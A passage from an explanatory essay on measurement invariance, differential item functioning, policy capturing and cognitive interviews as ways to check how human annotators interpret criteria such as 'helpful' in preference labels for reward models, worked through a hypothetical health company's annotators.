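It isn't always clear what $\theta$ describes. In *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators who used social media more often or had more experience of online toxicity tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to rate them as less harmful. If $\theta$ is the harmfulness of the prompt itself, these differences are a failure of invariance. But if $\theta$ is how much harm the annotator believes the prompt could do, the groups may understand "harmful" identically and hold different views. The health company has the simpler case because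 accuracy is a property of the response. Psychologists usually have the harder case because they measure people, and groups of people can really differ in what is being measured.

### Structure, loadings and intercepts

Factor analysis estimates a hidden quality from several questions about the same thing. Suppose annotators rate each response from 0 to 100 on whether it is helpful, correct, clear, reassuring and kind. For group $g$, the rating on question $j$ is

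$$x_j = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\theta + e_j.$$

The intercept $\tau_{jg}$ is the rating that the group gives to a response of average accuracy. The loading $\lambda_{jg}$ is how much the rating rises when accuracy rises by one unit, and $e_j$ is everything else. Vandenberg and Lance, in a 2000 review that Ghafouri and colleagues cite, recommended testing whether these parts match across groups by adding one requirement at a time.

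| Level | What has to match | A failure at the health company | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go together | "Helpful" rises and falls with "correct" for nurses, but with "kind" for support staff | The groups are rating different qualities |
| Metric | Loadings | One unit of accuracy raises "helpful" by 12 points for nurses and 4 for support staff | Support staff's labels teach a reward model less about accuracy |
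| Scalar | Intercepts | Support staff give 10 points more to equally accurate responses | The groups' average ratings aren't comparable |
| Strict | The variance of $e_j$ | Support staff's ratings scatter more around accuracy | Their ratings are noisier, or depend more on something else |

Psychologists care a lot about intercepts because they want to compare group averages. Intercepts matter less for preference labels, because extra points that a group gives to both responses cancel out when it chooses between them. Unequal loadings don't cancel, so metric invariance matters more than scalar invariance for a company that collects only choices.

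*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, ran all four tests. The researchers scored how well each model fit the answers on an index where 1 is perfect, and a common rule rejects a requirement that lowers the index by more than 0.01. Requiring equal loadings lowered it only from 0.982 to 0.980, but requiring equal intercepts lowered it to 0.965. So each question tracked overall support about equally strongly in every country, but equally supportive people in different countries answered some questions differently. When the researchers split support into two factors, requiring equal intercepts lowered the index by only 0.009, which passes, so the result can depend on how researchers define the construct.

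Passing the scalar test doesn't make individual scores interchangeable. Suppose the nurses give one response 80, the support staff give another 80, and both groups average 50. If the nurses' scores have a reliability of 0.9 and the support staff's 0.5, the best estimate for each response is closer to the average than its score, at 50 + 0.9 × 30 = 77 for the nurses' response and 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 65 for the support staff's. Sočan shows that comparing individuals by their total scores also requires equal reliability and equal group averages on the construct, though the error is fairly small when both groups are highly reliable. The company can equalize the averages by assigning responses at random.

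Internally consistent questionnaires often fail invariance tests. *Identifying and Minimizing Measurement Invariance among Intersectional Groups* (Gordon, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an analysis of 15 widely used measures in social and personality psychology. Nearly all had good internal consistency, meaning that people's answers to related questions were correlated, but only one showed good evidence of invariance.

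### Testing one question at a time

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance in a single question. A standard way to detect it is logistic regression. Suppose annotators answer yes or no to "Is this response helpful?" and let $P$ be the probability of a yes. Then

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b_0 + b_1\theta + b_2\,g + b_3\,\theta g,$$

where $g$ is 0 for nurses and 1 for support staff. The first two coefficients describe the nurses. The coefficient $b_2$ is how much readier the support staff are to say yes to a response of average accuracy, and $b_3$ is how much more or less weight they give to accuracy. If both are zero, the question works the same way for both groups.

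*Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) distinguishes uniform DIF, where only $b_2$ differs from zero, from non-uniform DIF, where $b_3$ differs from zero. The table shows both kinds, with $\theta$ measured in standard deviations from average accuracy. The nurses have $b_0 = 0$ and $b_1 = 1.5$.

| Accuracy of the response | Nurses say yes | Support staff, uniform DIF ($b_2 = 0.8$, $b_3 = 0$) | Support staff, non-uniform DIF ($b_2 = 0$, $b_3 = -1$) |
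|---|---|---|---|
| Low ($\theta = -1$) | 18% | 33% | 38% |
| Average ($\theta = 0$) | 50% | 69% | 50% |
| High ($\theta = 1$) | 82% | 91% | 62% |

With uniform DIF, the support staff say yes more often than the nurses at every level of accuracy. With non-uniform DIF, accuracy affects their answers only a third as much as it affects the nurses', as we would expect from people who judge mostly by comfort. In that case, if the company shows equal numbers of the three kinds of response, both groups will say yes 50% of the time. Comparing overall rates would therefore miss the problem, and the company would need to compare the groups' rates at each level of accuracy to see it.

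A flag is a reason to look at a question's wording and at what the two groups may be responding to, but Wallin and Huang stress that a flagged question isn't necessarily biased.

### Finding something to match on

To compare responses of equal accuracy, the company needs a measure of accuracy that works the same way for both groups. Psychologists have the same problem when they match people. They often match on the total score from a test's other questions, which helps only if most of those questions are sound. Some researchers remove questions that look faulty and repeat the analysis, but this helps only if the remaining questions are sound.

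Wallin and Huang give an example in which a wrong assumption about one question distorts the whole comparison. Suppose two groups take a five-question test. At equal ability, members of both groups have the same log-odds of answering each of the first three questions correctly, but the second group's log-odds are 0.6 higher on the fourth question and 0.8 higher on the fifth. A researcher wrongly assumes that the fifth question works the same way for both groups and uses it as the anchor, the question that puts both groups on one scale. The researcher will then find differences of −0.8 on the first three questions, −0.2 on the fourth and 0 on the fifth, and will overestimate the second group's average ability by 0.8. This description fits the answers exactly as well as the true one, so collecting more data from the same test won't correct the error.

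One solution is to assume that most questions are fair and choose the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute differences. This sets the median difference to zero, which gives the correct answer in the example. But if three of the five questions were easier for the second group by 0.6, the same method would classify those three as fair and the two fair questions as faulty.

The health company has the advantage that both groups can rate the same responses. A response's accuracy doesn't depend on who rates it, so any average difference between the groups comes from the annotators. The company still needs to know how accurate each response is. If it estimates accuracy from the annotators' ratings, and most annotators judge by comfort, it will match responses on comfort. Expert ratings or fact-checking would avoid this. If the company instead wants to compare how strict annotators are about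 harm, it is measuring people and faces the full anchor problem.

### Choices between two responses

The same idea works with the Bradley-Terry model if a response's score depends on its features. Let $x_{Ak}$ and $x_{Bk}$ be the amounts of feature $k$ in responses A and B. The log-odds that an annotator in group $g$ prefers B are

$$\log\frac{P_g(B \succ A)}{P_g(A \succ B)} = \sum_k (\beta_k + \gamma_{kg})(x_{Bk} - x_{Ak}).$$

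Here $\beta_k$ is the weight that the reference group, the nurses, gives to feature $k$, and $\gamma_{kg}$ is how much group $g$'s weight differs from the nurses' weight. If every $\gamma_{kg}$ is zero, the groups choose by the same standard.

In the nervous speaker pair, response A scored 8 for accuracy and 2 for comfort, and B scored 3 and 7. If we ignore practicality and the nurses give accuracy a weight of 0.4 and comfort 0.1, their log-odds of choosing B are 0.4 × (−5) + 0.1 × 5 = −1.5, a probability of 18%. If the support staff swap these weights, they will choose B 82% of the time. With equal numbers in each group, B wins half of the comparisons, and an ordinary reward model will score the two responses as equally good, although the nurses prefer A and the support staff prefer B.

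The company should compare the ratios of the weights instead of their sizes. If the support staff had weights of 0.2 and 0.05, half as large as the nurses', they would have the same relative priorities but follow them less reliably. They might be guessing more often, or judging partly by a quality that nobody scored. A retest would help distinguish these possibilities.

The company doesn't need to decide in advance which groups to compare. Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis (2011), in *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, developed a way to find them from information about the raters. The steps are:

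1. Fit one Bradley-Terry model to everyone.
2. Test whether its scores vary with each recorded characteristic, such as age or gender.
3. Split the sample on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of variation, at the point that most improves the fit.
4. Repeat within each part until no significant variation remains or the part is too small.

The researchers tried the method on 192 people who each looked at all 15 pairs of photographs of the six finalists in the television show *Germany's Next Topmodel* and chose the more attractive woman in each pair. The method separated the 30 people over 52 from everyone else, at an age boundary the researchers hadn't set. Among the rest, it separated 35 regular viewers of the latest season, then split the remaining people into 71 men and 56 women. Each of the four groups ranked the finalists differently.

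This result shows who ranked the finalists differently but not which criteria they used. It also depends on everyone comparing the same six options, whereas a preference dataset may contain thousands of responses that each appear once or twice. The company would therefore have to test whether feature weights, rather than the scores of individual responses, vary between annotators. The general method allows this because it can test any parameter of a fitted model. The software page *Recursive Partitioning Based on Psychometric Models* lists a 2015 extension called Rasch trees for detecting DIF in test questions.

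### What "conservative" means to Black and white Americans

Up to half of Black Americans describe themselves as conservative in national surveys, but Black voters overwhelmingly support the Democratic Party. One explanation is that many are conservatives who support Democrats out of group loyalty or social pressure. The Argument's *Black conservatives used to vote for Democrats. Will they always?* describes a 2022 paper that found Black voters were more likely to identify as Democrats, and to donate to Barack Obama, when they faced a Black interviewer. This explanation assumes that "conservative" means the same thing to everybody.

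Jefferson (2024), in *The Curious Case of Black "Conservatives"*, argues that many Black respondents are unfamiliar with the terms "liberal" and "conservative" and misapply them. CDDRL's *'Black Conservatism' and Familiarity with Ideological Concepts*, a summary from a Stanford research center, gives the main figures, which come from the American National Election Studies. From 1972 to 2016, the correlation between party and self-described ideology averaged 0.44 for white respondents and 0.12 for Black respondents. In 2016 it was 0.73 for white respondents and 0.001 for Black respondents.

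Social pressure could also produce a low correlation by separating people's party from their ideology, so Jefferson tested whether people knew the terms "liberal" and "conservative." His five-question scale measured whether respondents identified Democrats and their presidential nominees as liberal, Republicans and theirs as conservative, and the Republican Party as the more conservative one. In 2012, 30% called Obama conservative and 29% called his Republican opponent, Mitt Romney, liberal.

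Black respondents who scored higher on this scale were less likely to call themselves conservative, and high scorers who did were more likely to be Republicans. Among white respondents, familiarity didn't predict ideology. The pattern for Black respondents held after Jefferson controlled for religiosity, the interviewer's race, and views on economic and social policy. Controlling for policy views makes the comparison resemble a DIF test, because it compares people with similar politics who differ in how well they know the labels.

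This is good evidence that the question works differently for people who don't know the terms, and that pooling everyone's answers misrepresents Black political opinion. It is less clear whether those people give "conservative" a meaning of their own, such as cautious or traditional, or have no firm idea what it means. A retest could help distinguish these two explanations too.

The case also suggests that an obvious grouping may stand in for another difference. Jefferson started with race but found that familiarity with the terms explained much of the puzzle. If the health company's nurses and support staff differ, the company should check whether the cause is how well each group knows the instructions.

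### Tests on AI ratings

As of late 2026, no published study seems to have run a formal invariance test on human preference or safety labels for AI systems, though researchers have compared groups in simpler ways. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected safety ratings for AI-generated images, used rank tests to compare how severely demographic groups rated harm, and measured agreement within and between groups. These methods can show that groups rate images differently, but not whether a group interprets "harmful" differently or just objects to more images.

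*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) ran a DIF analysis on HarmBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI models refuse harmful requests. It compared models with the same estimated ability to refuse, to see whether their developer or type of access affected which items they passed. The 48 closed models passed 77.6% of items on average and the 33 open-weight ones 50.7%, but the closed models may simply be better at refusing. The respondents were AI models, so the analysis doesn't show how people interpret "harmful".

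The closest precedent for the health company is Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, who compared language models with human annotators of hate speech. The human data contain ratings of 50,070 social media comments by 11,143 people on ten questions, which range from the comment's sentiment to whether it calls for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol modeled the log-odds that a rater picks one answer over the next milder one as

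$$\theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k,$$

where $\theta_n$ is how hateful comment $n$ is, $\delta_i$ is how much hatefulness question $i$ requires, $\alpha_j$ is the rater's reluctance to find hate, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for answer $k$. This separates a rater who is reluctant in general from a question that works differently for one group.

Nine models and the human raters ranked the comments similarly (rank correlation 0.916). But the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale than on the human one, which suggests that the models answered yes only to far more extreme comments. To align the two scales, Sachdeva and Boudol assumed that the sentiment question worked the same way for people and models. If that assumption is wrong, every question on one scale shifts by the same amount, but the distances between questions don't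 change, so this finding still holds.

The models also agreed well with one another on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. But the thresholds between their answers were out of order, so the answer scale was working badly in a way that the agreement score didn't reveal.

### What group comparisons miss

Many preference datasets don't contain enough information for these tests. Ghafouri and colleagues note that testing for differing interpretations requires data on the annotators and several items per construct. If annotators only answer "Which response do you prefer?", there are no related questions to run factor analysis on.

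Comparing groups on a particular response also takes several labels from each group. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether an AI judge can replace human annotators, requires a minimum number of labels per item from every group it tests separately. MultiPref has only four annotators per pair in total. A company needs about 390 independent labels from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group says yes 50% of the time and another 60%. Estimating feature weights is more practical because it pools many pairs, but someone has to score each response for accuracy, comfort and anything else that might matter.

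More basically, these tests compare groups, so they detect an interpretation only if it is more common in one group than another. Suppose 20 of the 100 nurses and 20 of the 100 support staff judge like the second group in the non-uniform example above, and everyone else judges like the nurses in that example. Both groups will call 22% of the inaccurate responses and 78% of the accurate ones helpful. The coefficients $b_2$ and $b_3$ will be zero, although 40 of the 200 annotators have a different standard. If Sam is the only such annotator, he will raise the support staff's rate of yes answers on inaccurate responses from 18.2% to 18.4%. And if everyone in both groups judges by comfort, the groups will match.

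Mixture models address part of this problem by estimating the groups from the answers themselves. Wallin and Huang give one reason to use them: people may interpret wording differently in ways that were not recorded. A company could look for a cluster of annotators who judge by comfort, whatever their previous jobs. But it would have to estimate together who belongs to each cluster and which questions work the same way in every cluster, which requires further assumptions. Wallin and Huang list reliable inference in this situation as an open problem. A mixture model also needs enough people in each cluster to describe it, so it is a poor way to find one unusual annotator.

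### Whether the tests are too strict

Some psychologists think researchers apply invariance tests too strictly. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) reexamines the General System Justification Scale, eight statements that measure whether people think their society is fair. The scale had failed the scalar test in data on 30 countries, and earlier researchers concluded that comparing national averages wasn't justified.

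One objection to invariance testing is that a scale can fail because people within a country agree. In Serbia and Lebanon, most people rejected the statements, so their answers bunched near the bottom of the scale. Factor analysis needs variation within each group to estimate loadings and intercepts, and the model fit poorly in the countries with the least variation. When the researchers grouped countries by how much their answers varied, only the most varied group reached acceptable scalar invariance.

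They also tried a statistical adjustment that makes the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across countries. It reduced the spread of national averages from 0.70 to 0.14 and moved Türkiye, Serbia and Greece slightly above India. Yet the unadjusted averages correlated more strongly with outside measures of social mobility and quality of government (0.60 for the latter). The paper concludes that the adjustment removed real differences between societies and recommends checking national scores against outside evidence instead of requiring invariance.

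Welzel and colleagues (2021) made an older version of this argument in *Non-Invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*. They argued that failures of invariance often follow from the arithmetic of closed-ended scales and have little effect on how well national scores relate to other things. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) replies that several of their main arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. The papers disagree partly about what a score represents. If one underlying attitude produces the answers to all the questions, those answers should relate to it in the same way in every group. If the score is just a total, like an index of wealth that adds up a house, savings and a car, its parts needn't move together. According to the reply, Welzel and colleagues treated values as the second kind of score without enough theoretical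 justification and without discussing the drawbacks for validating the questions.

The correlation with quality of government shows that the national averages contain useful information, but not that each question works the same way in every country. The averages could be distorted in some countries and still correlate at 0.60 with something else. The evidence therefore supports cautious comparisons between countries more than it supports treating individual answers as interchangeable.

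Because reward models treat labels as interchangeable, a health company has more reason than a cross-cultural psychologist to want invariance. *The Mismeasure of Culture* accepts strict tests for decisions about individuals, such as hiring and admissions. But its warning about agreement also applies to annotators. If all the nurses give the maximum harm rating to responses that recommend borrowing someone else's prescription, a factor analysis can't use their ratings because they don't vary, and discarding the ratings would remove a clear professional judgment.

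Outside evidence can also help when an invariance test shows a difference but doesn't explain it. The company could follow users who received responses that the two groups rated differently, and record whether they understood their symptoms and what they did next. If the nurses' ratings predicted these outcomes better, the company would have a reason to prefer their standard that didn't depend on either group's definition of "helpful".

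## Finding out how an individual annotator interprets a criterion

Comparing former nurses with former support workers won't reveal Sam's interpretation of "helpful" if he is the only support worker who judges by comfort. The health company can study him individually by showing him pairs on which different interpretations lead to different choices. It can also work out from his past labels which qualities he rewards, ask him what he is judging by, or change the instruction and see whether his labels change.

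### Pairs that separate the readings

Ordinary pairs often show little about how an annotator interprets a criterion, because the better response may be both more accurate and kinder. The company can instead write pairs in which one response is informative but cold and the other is warm but uninformative. Suppose a user can't sleep the night before an exam. The cold response reads, "Stress keeps the brain alert, which delays sleep. One short night usually affects an exam less than people expect." The warm one reads, "That sounds exhausting, and many people have been exactly where you are. Be gentle with yourself tonight, whatever happens." Ines should choose the first and Sam the second. Both responses are 19 words long, so Leo's habit of picking the longer one can't be mistaken for either interpretation.

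One pair isn't enough, because people sometimes choose against their own standard. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that they do so on a given pair. If the company shows an odd number of pairs, $n$, and assigns the annotator whichever reading won the majority, it will assign the wrong one with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,\varepsilon^{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-k}.$$

An $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 would fit the retest results in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* if all the preferences were equally firm. The table gives the fewest pairs needed to keep the risk of a wrong assignment below 5% and below 1%.

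| Chance of choosing against one's own reading | Pairs needed for a risk below 5% | Pairs needed for a risk below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 5 |
| 20% | 7 | 13 |
| 30% | 17 | 31 |

A stark contrast between the two responses helps by lowering the error rate, and halving that rate from 20% to 10% cuts the number of pairs needed by more than half. At a 20% error rate, a company that gave seven pairs to each of 200 annotators would misclassify about seven annotators.

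These calculations assume that everyone holds one of the two readings. Ada prefers responses that give the user something to do, and neither response about the exam does that, so she might choose each about half the time. The company would need roughly 25 pairs to tell someone who chooses the informative response 80% of the time from someone who chooses it 50% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way. A better plan is to write three sets of seven pairs, one comparing informative responses with warm ones, one comparing informative with practical, and one comparing warm with practical. Each annotator's preferred quality appears in two of the sets. At a 20% error rate, the annotator will choose it in most pairs of both sets about 93% of the time, whatever they choose in the third.

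This method can only find interpretations that somebody thought of. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean polite would look like Ada on the first set of pairs, but would seem to have no interpretation at all across all three sets. The responses may also differ in ways the company didn't intend. Warm replies might sound less professional, for example, so the company should have other people rate the finished responses for accuracy, comfort and practicality before using them. An annotator who has to choose between two deficient replies may also fall back on a priority that rarely matters in ordinary work, where many replies are both accurate and kind.

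Some existing datasets contain natural test pairs, but only for certain qualities. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dataset can't be used to measure a preference for a quality that doesn't differ within its pairs. It found that the responses in PRISM, which came from 21 models, differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Those in Community Alignment, whose creators had asked a single model for four responses with diverse values, differed more in content. The health company could create test pairs in a similar way, by asking one model for both an informative and a comforting reply to each prompt.

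### Inferring a policy from ordinary labels

Sam may already have labeled thousands of pairs. Policy capturing, a method from the psychology of judgment, uses such records to estimate how much weight a person gives each feature of what they judge. The company scores every response on features such as the number of facts, sympathetic phrases and practical steps, then fits a regression to predict Sam's ratings from those scores. If Sam chose between two responses instead of rating them, the company can fit a Bradley-Terry model with feature weights, as it would for a group.

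The weights show what Sam rewards, but the company also wants to know how far that departs from what the designers want. Psychologists answer this with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik proposed in the 1950s. It treats a person's judgment and the truth they are trying to judge as two separate functions of the same observable features, or cues. If $X_j$ is the score of a response on cue $j$, then

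$$Y_s = \sum_j \beta_{s,j} X_j + \varepsilon_s, \qquad Y_e = \sum_j \beta_{e,j} X_j + \varepsilon_e.$$

$Y_s$ is Sam's rating and $Y_e$ is the criterion, here an expert's rating of the response's accuracy. The lens model equation breaks down the correlation between them:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}.$$

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results from 78 papers covering 259 tasks in which people made predictions from a set of cues. The last column gives the averages.

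| Term | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| $r_a$ (achievement) | The correlation between the person's judgments and the criterion | 0.55 |
| $R_s$ (consistency) | How well the cues predict the person's judgments, and so how steadily the person applies a policy | 0.80 |
| $R_e$ (predictability) | How well the cues predict the criterion | 0.79 |
| $G$ (matching) | The correlation between the two regressions' predictions, and so how closely the person's policy matches the best one | 0.81 |
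| $C$ | The correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained | 0.05 |

Suppose the company includes the expert's accuracy score among the cues. The cues then predict the criterion perfectly, so $R_e$ is 1 and the second term disappears. Sam rates by comfort, whose correlation with accuracy is 1/3, so his $G$ is 1/3. He applies this policy consistently, with an $R_s$ of 0.95, so his achievement is 1/3 × 1 × 0.95, or about 0.32. When Ines is distracted, her policy still matches the designers' perfectly, so her $G$ is 1, but her $R_s$ is only 0.71 and her achievement is therefore 0.71. These are the same correlations with accuracy we found when we split their ratings into stable and random parts.

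If the company could count only visible features, and those predicted accuracy with an $R_e$ of 0.80, the two figures would fall to 0.25 and 0.57, even though neither annotator had changed. The equation separates the features' limited predictive power from the annotator's own shortcomings.

It also predicts that if the company replaced each annotator with a perfectly consistent model of their policy, achievement would become $G R_e$. Ines's would rise to 1, but Sam's would barely change, as it would if the company averaged his repeated ratings. Across Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks, the models would have achieved 0.64 on average, compared with 0.55 for the people they were based on.

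They also found that people's policies tended to match better on tasks where people were more consistent (a correlation of 0.42). This gives a company some reason to treat consistency as a weak clue to validity. The figures are averages for each task, so they don't show that the more consistent of two annotators on the same task has the better policy. $R_s$ also differs from retest agreement. Someone who consistently follows a rule that a weighted sum can't describe would do well on a retest but have a lower $R_s$.

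Matching averaged 0.88 on tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 on tasks with more. Chatbot responses have far more than three cues, so low matching may be common among annotators even when nobody has misread the instructions.

### How many labels a policy takes

Policy capturing needs a lot of data from each person. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, estimated how 1,396 participants in PRISM weighted 12 features of responses, such as length, formatting and refusal language. Length had the strongest association with ratings. Its average weight was 0.23, and stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of participants preferred shorter responses, other things being equal.

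Chen and colleagues showed that such people existed but couldn't reliably identify them. When they split each person's conversations in half at random and estimated the weights from each half, the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. The typical participant had six conversations. Even in simulations with real differences of the estimated size, the correlation for length was only 0.044, so the low correlation doesn't mean the differences weren't real. The formula for the reliability of several questions combined implies that a correlation of 0.8 would take about 87 times as much data as each half contained, or roughly 250 conversations per person. An annotator who labels 2,000 items could supply that, but most participants in public datasets can't. Designed pairs need far fewer labels because each one isolates the relevant contrast.

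A company can do better with fewer labels by concentrating on a feature that strongly divides people. Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired responses. This small neural network describes each pair using a few features from a larger set. A language model then described each feature in words. In Community Alignment, the feature that divided annotators most was whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Estimating each annotator's weight for this feature from up to 16 conversations improved predictions of their other choices by as much as 1.1%.

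*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) found that a reward model could adapt well to a set of preferences from five examples, with gains leveling off at around 100. But predicting someone's choices is easier than identifying their criterion. A model that can't tell length apart from informativeness will still predict Ines's choices well wherever longer replies are also more informative.

### Why a weight may not be a criterion

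Policy capturing is generally prone to this confusion of features. Chen and colleagues found that participants tended to perceive longer responses as more factual, so a positive weight on length could come from Leo, who counts lines, or from Ines, who sees a longer reply as containing more information. The study's measure of factual content, a count of numbers and capitalized words, had almost no relationship with how factual participants thought a response was. If the company used that measure as its cue for accuracy, Ines might appear not to care about accuracy.

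A weight also describes choices in one dataset, not a general attitude. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political center or left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those prompts. Similarly, an annotator who penalized comforting replies to questions about opening hours might value them highly for questions from frightened users.

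Finally, people may not combine features linearly. Ada may want one practical step and not care about a second or third. If most responses contain at least one, a linear model will give practicality a small weight, even though it is the first thing she checks. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that assuming linear preferences can mislead researchers about which criteria matter most. Its algorithm assumes only that a better score on a criterion never makes a response worse. In the lens model, nonlinear policies and missing cues show up as a $C$ above zero. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average $C$ of 0.13 when people had to find the cues themselves, as annotators do when they read a response, compared with 0.03 when the researchers supplied them.

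One way to catch such errors is to put the inferred criterion into words and let the annotator correct it. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model list reasons for choosing each option in a set of choices and condense them into 10 or 15 named dimensions. After each choice, their system displayed the preferences it had inferred, and participants could keep, remove or change them. In experiments on moral dilemmas and movies, with about 450 people each, restricting the system to the named dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, and participants' corrections could improve them further. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't run an experiment with people on chatbot responses. The method may work less well there, since the dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14 to 17% in the other domains.

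### Asking the annotator

The company could ask Sam what he thinks "helpful" means. In a cognitive interview, a researcher watches someone answer real items and asks how they understood the question and reached their answer. Some interviewers have people think aloud as they work, and others ask them to restate the question in their own words. Sam might say, "It's asking which one would make the person feel better." The company would then learn in a minute what it might need hundreds of his labels to infer.

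If 10% of annotators share an interpretation, the 10 to 20 interviews that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend have a 65% to 88% chance of including at least one of them. If Sam is the only one of 200 annotators with his interpretation, 20 randomly chosen interviews have a 10% chance of including him. The company would do better to interview annotators who are consistent on retests but often disagree with the expert.

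Unlike designed pairs, interviews can reveal interpretations that nobody had thought of. But they depend on people knowing what they judge by, and evidence has long shown that people often don't. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but explained their choices without mentioning position. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues secretly swapped the photographs of faces people had chosen, and people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many explained in detail why they preferred a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

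In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with preference labels. Fifty annotators each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for a reason showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One person had chosen a response that explained how Lucifer became associated with the planet Venus. When the page showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the person praised it as specific and accurate.

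This is good evidence that a written reason may describe whatever text is in front of the annotator, but weaker evidence that annotators don't know their own preferences. These participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many of their choices may have been close to random. A swap counted as noticed only if the person explicitly wrote that the response wasn't the one they had picked, and someone who suspected a software fault might not have mentioned it. Overall, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Some also gave reasons that fit the response they had originally chosen, without mentioning any change.

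Asking people to approve a description of their preferences has the same problem. If Sam will accept a choice he never made, he may also accept a profile that doesn't fit him. So in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments, the improved predictions are better evidence that the profiles fit than the participants' preference for them is.

Movva and colleagues compared the features their method had found with the reasons annotators wrote for their choices. In 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the written reasons matched at least one of the four or so features on which the two responses differed most, compared with 33.3% for other features chosen at random. So annotators usually mentioned a real difference between the responses, but someone inventing a reason afterward would do the same. The match therefore doesn't establish that the difference they mentioned drove their choice.

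### Better questions to ask

PRISM's participants rated how important seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, were to them in general. Chen and colleagues found that these ratings barely predicted how much weight people gave to the text features meant to match those qualities, though people did tend to favor models that others perceived as strong on the qualities they valued. Concrete complaints were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight in their other conversations, even when the requests came first. The company might therefore learn more by asking Sam what he would change about a particular reply than by asking how much he values accuracy.

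The order of questions matters too. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, had raters choose the better of two recordings overall and locked that answer before showing them questions about six specific qualities. Raters couldn't change their overall choice to fit their later answers, but they could still adjust those answers to fit the choice. Sam, for example, might rate the warm reply as more accurate because he has already picked it. To reduce this effect, the company could have a different annotator rate accuracy, or ask Sam about it in another session.

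Choice blindness is mainly a problem for explanations of past choices. When Sam says what he takes "helpful" to mean, he is describing how he understands an instruction, which he may know better than why he made a particular click. The company can also check his answer against his choices on the designed pairs. If he says "helpful" means comforting, he should choose the warm reply on most of them. If he says it means accurate but keeps choosing the warm replies, the company should rely on his labels rather than his description to work out what the reward model will learn from him.

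### Changing the instruction

The company can also replace the single word with something more specific and see whether the labels change. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rubrics with examples, and splitting a broad criterion like "high quality" into parts, such as accuracy, completeness and clear writing. If the company still needs one overall judgment, they suggest stating the priorities, for example by telling annotators to put accuracy before fluency.

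Suppose the company tells Sam that "helpful" means accurate and gives him the designed pairs again. Some of his labels would change even without the new instruction, so the company should estimate that rate from similar annotators who relabel under the old wording. With a 20% error rate, Sam would change 32% of his labels between two sessions under the old wording, and 68% if the new wording moves him fully to accuracy. Over 20 pairs, that is about six changes under the old wording and 14 under the new. Ines, who already judged by accuracy, should change about six either way. The company should use pairs on which the readings conflict. On ordinary pairs, the kinder response is often the more accurate one, so Sam's labels could barely change even if his criterion did.

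A large change in Sam's labels shows that the old word left room for a different reading, and it also improves the labels. It doesn't show whether he had misunderstood the word or is now following a rule he disagrees with. If his labels don't change, he may be ignoring the instruction, or he may be interpreting the new words in his own way too.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rubrics but don't test whether rubrics make annotators' interpretations converge. A narrower question may not always be clearer. In the emotional support study by Chi and colleagues, members of the public agreed poorly even on the narrow question about endorsement. Older research is more encouraging about teaching people a policy. Karelaia and Hogarth compared studies that gave people different kinds of feedback, such as the correct answer, a description of their own weights, or information about how the cues relate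 to the criterion, and found that information about the cues was the most effective. By analogy, telling Sam that a sympathetic tone should count for little compared with a correct explanation may help more than telling him which labels were wrong.

If the company splits the criterion so that annotators rate accuracy, comfort and practicality separately, its designers also have to decide how much each rating should count in the reward. With a single criterion, Sam made that choice implicitly when he labeled.

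### Anchoring vignettes

Another approach is to have everyone rate the same examples. Gary King, Christopher Murray, Joshua Salomon and Ajay Tandon introduced anchoring vignettes in 2004 to compare survey answers across countries. People rate their own situation, then rate several short descriptions of fictional people on the same scale. In one of their examples, Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents rated theirs. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the fictional people, Mexican respondents came out higher.

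The company could have each annotator rate the same three equally comforting replies, one wrong, one partly right and one fully accurate. Suppose a generous annotator rates them 60, 75 and 90, and a strict one rates them 20, 45 and 70. If the generous annotator then gives a new response 80 and the strict one gives it 55, both have placed it between the partly right and fully accurate replies, so the company can treat the two ratings as equivalent.

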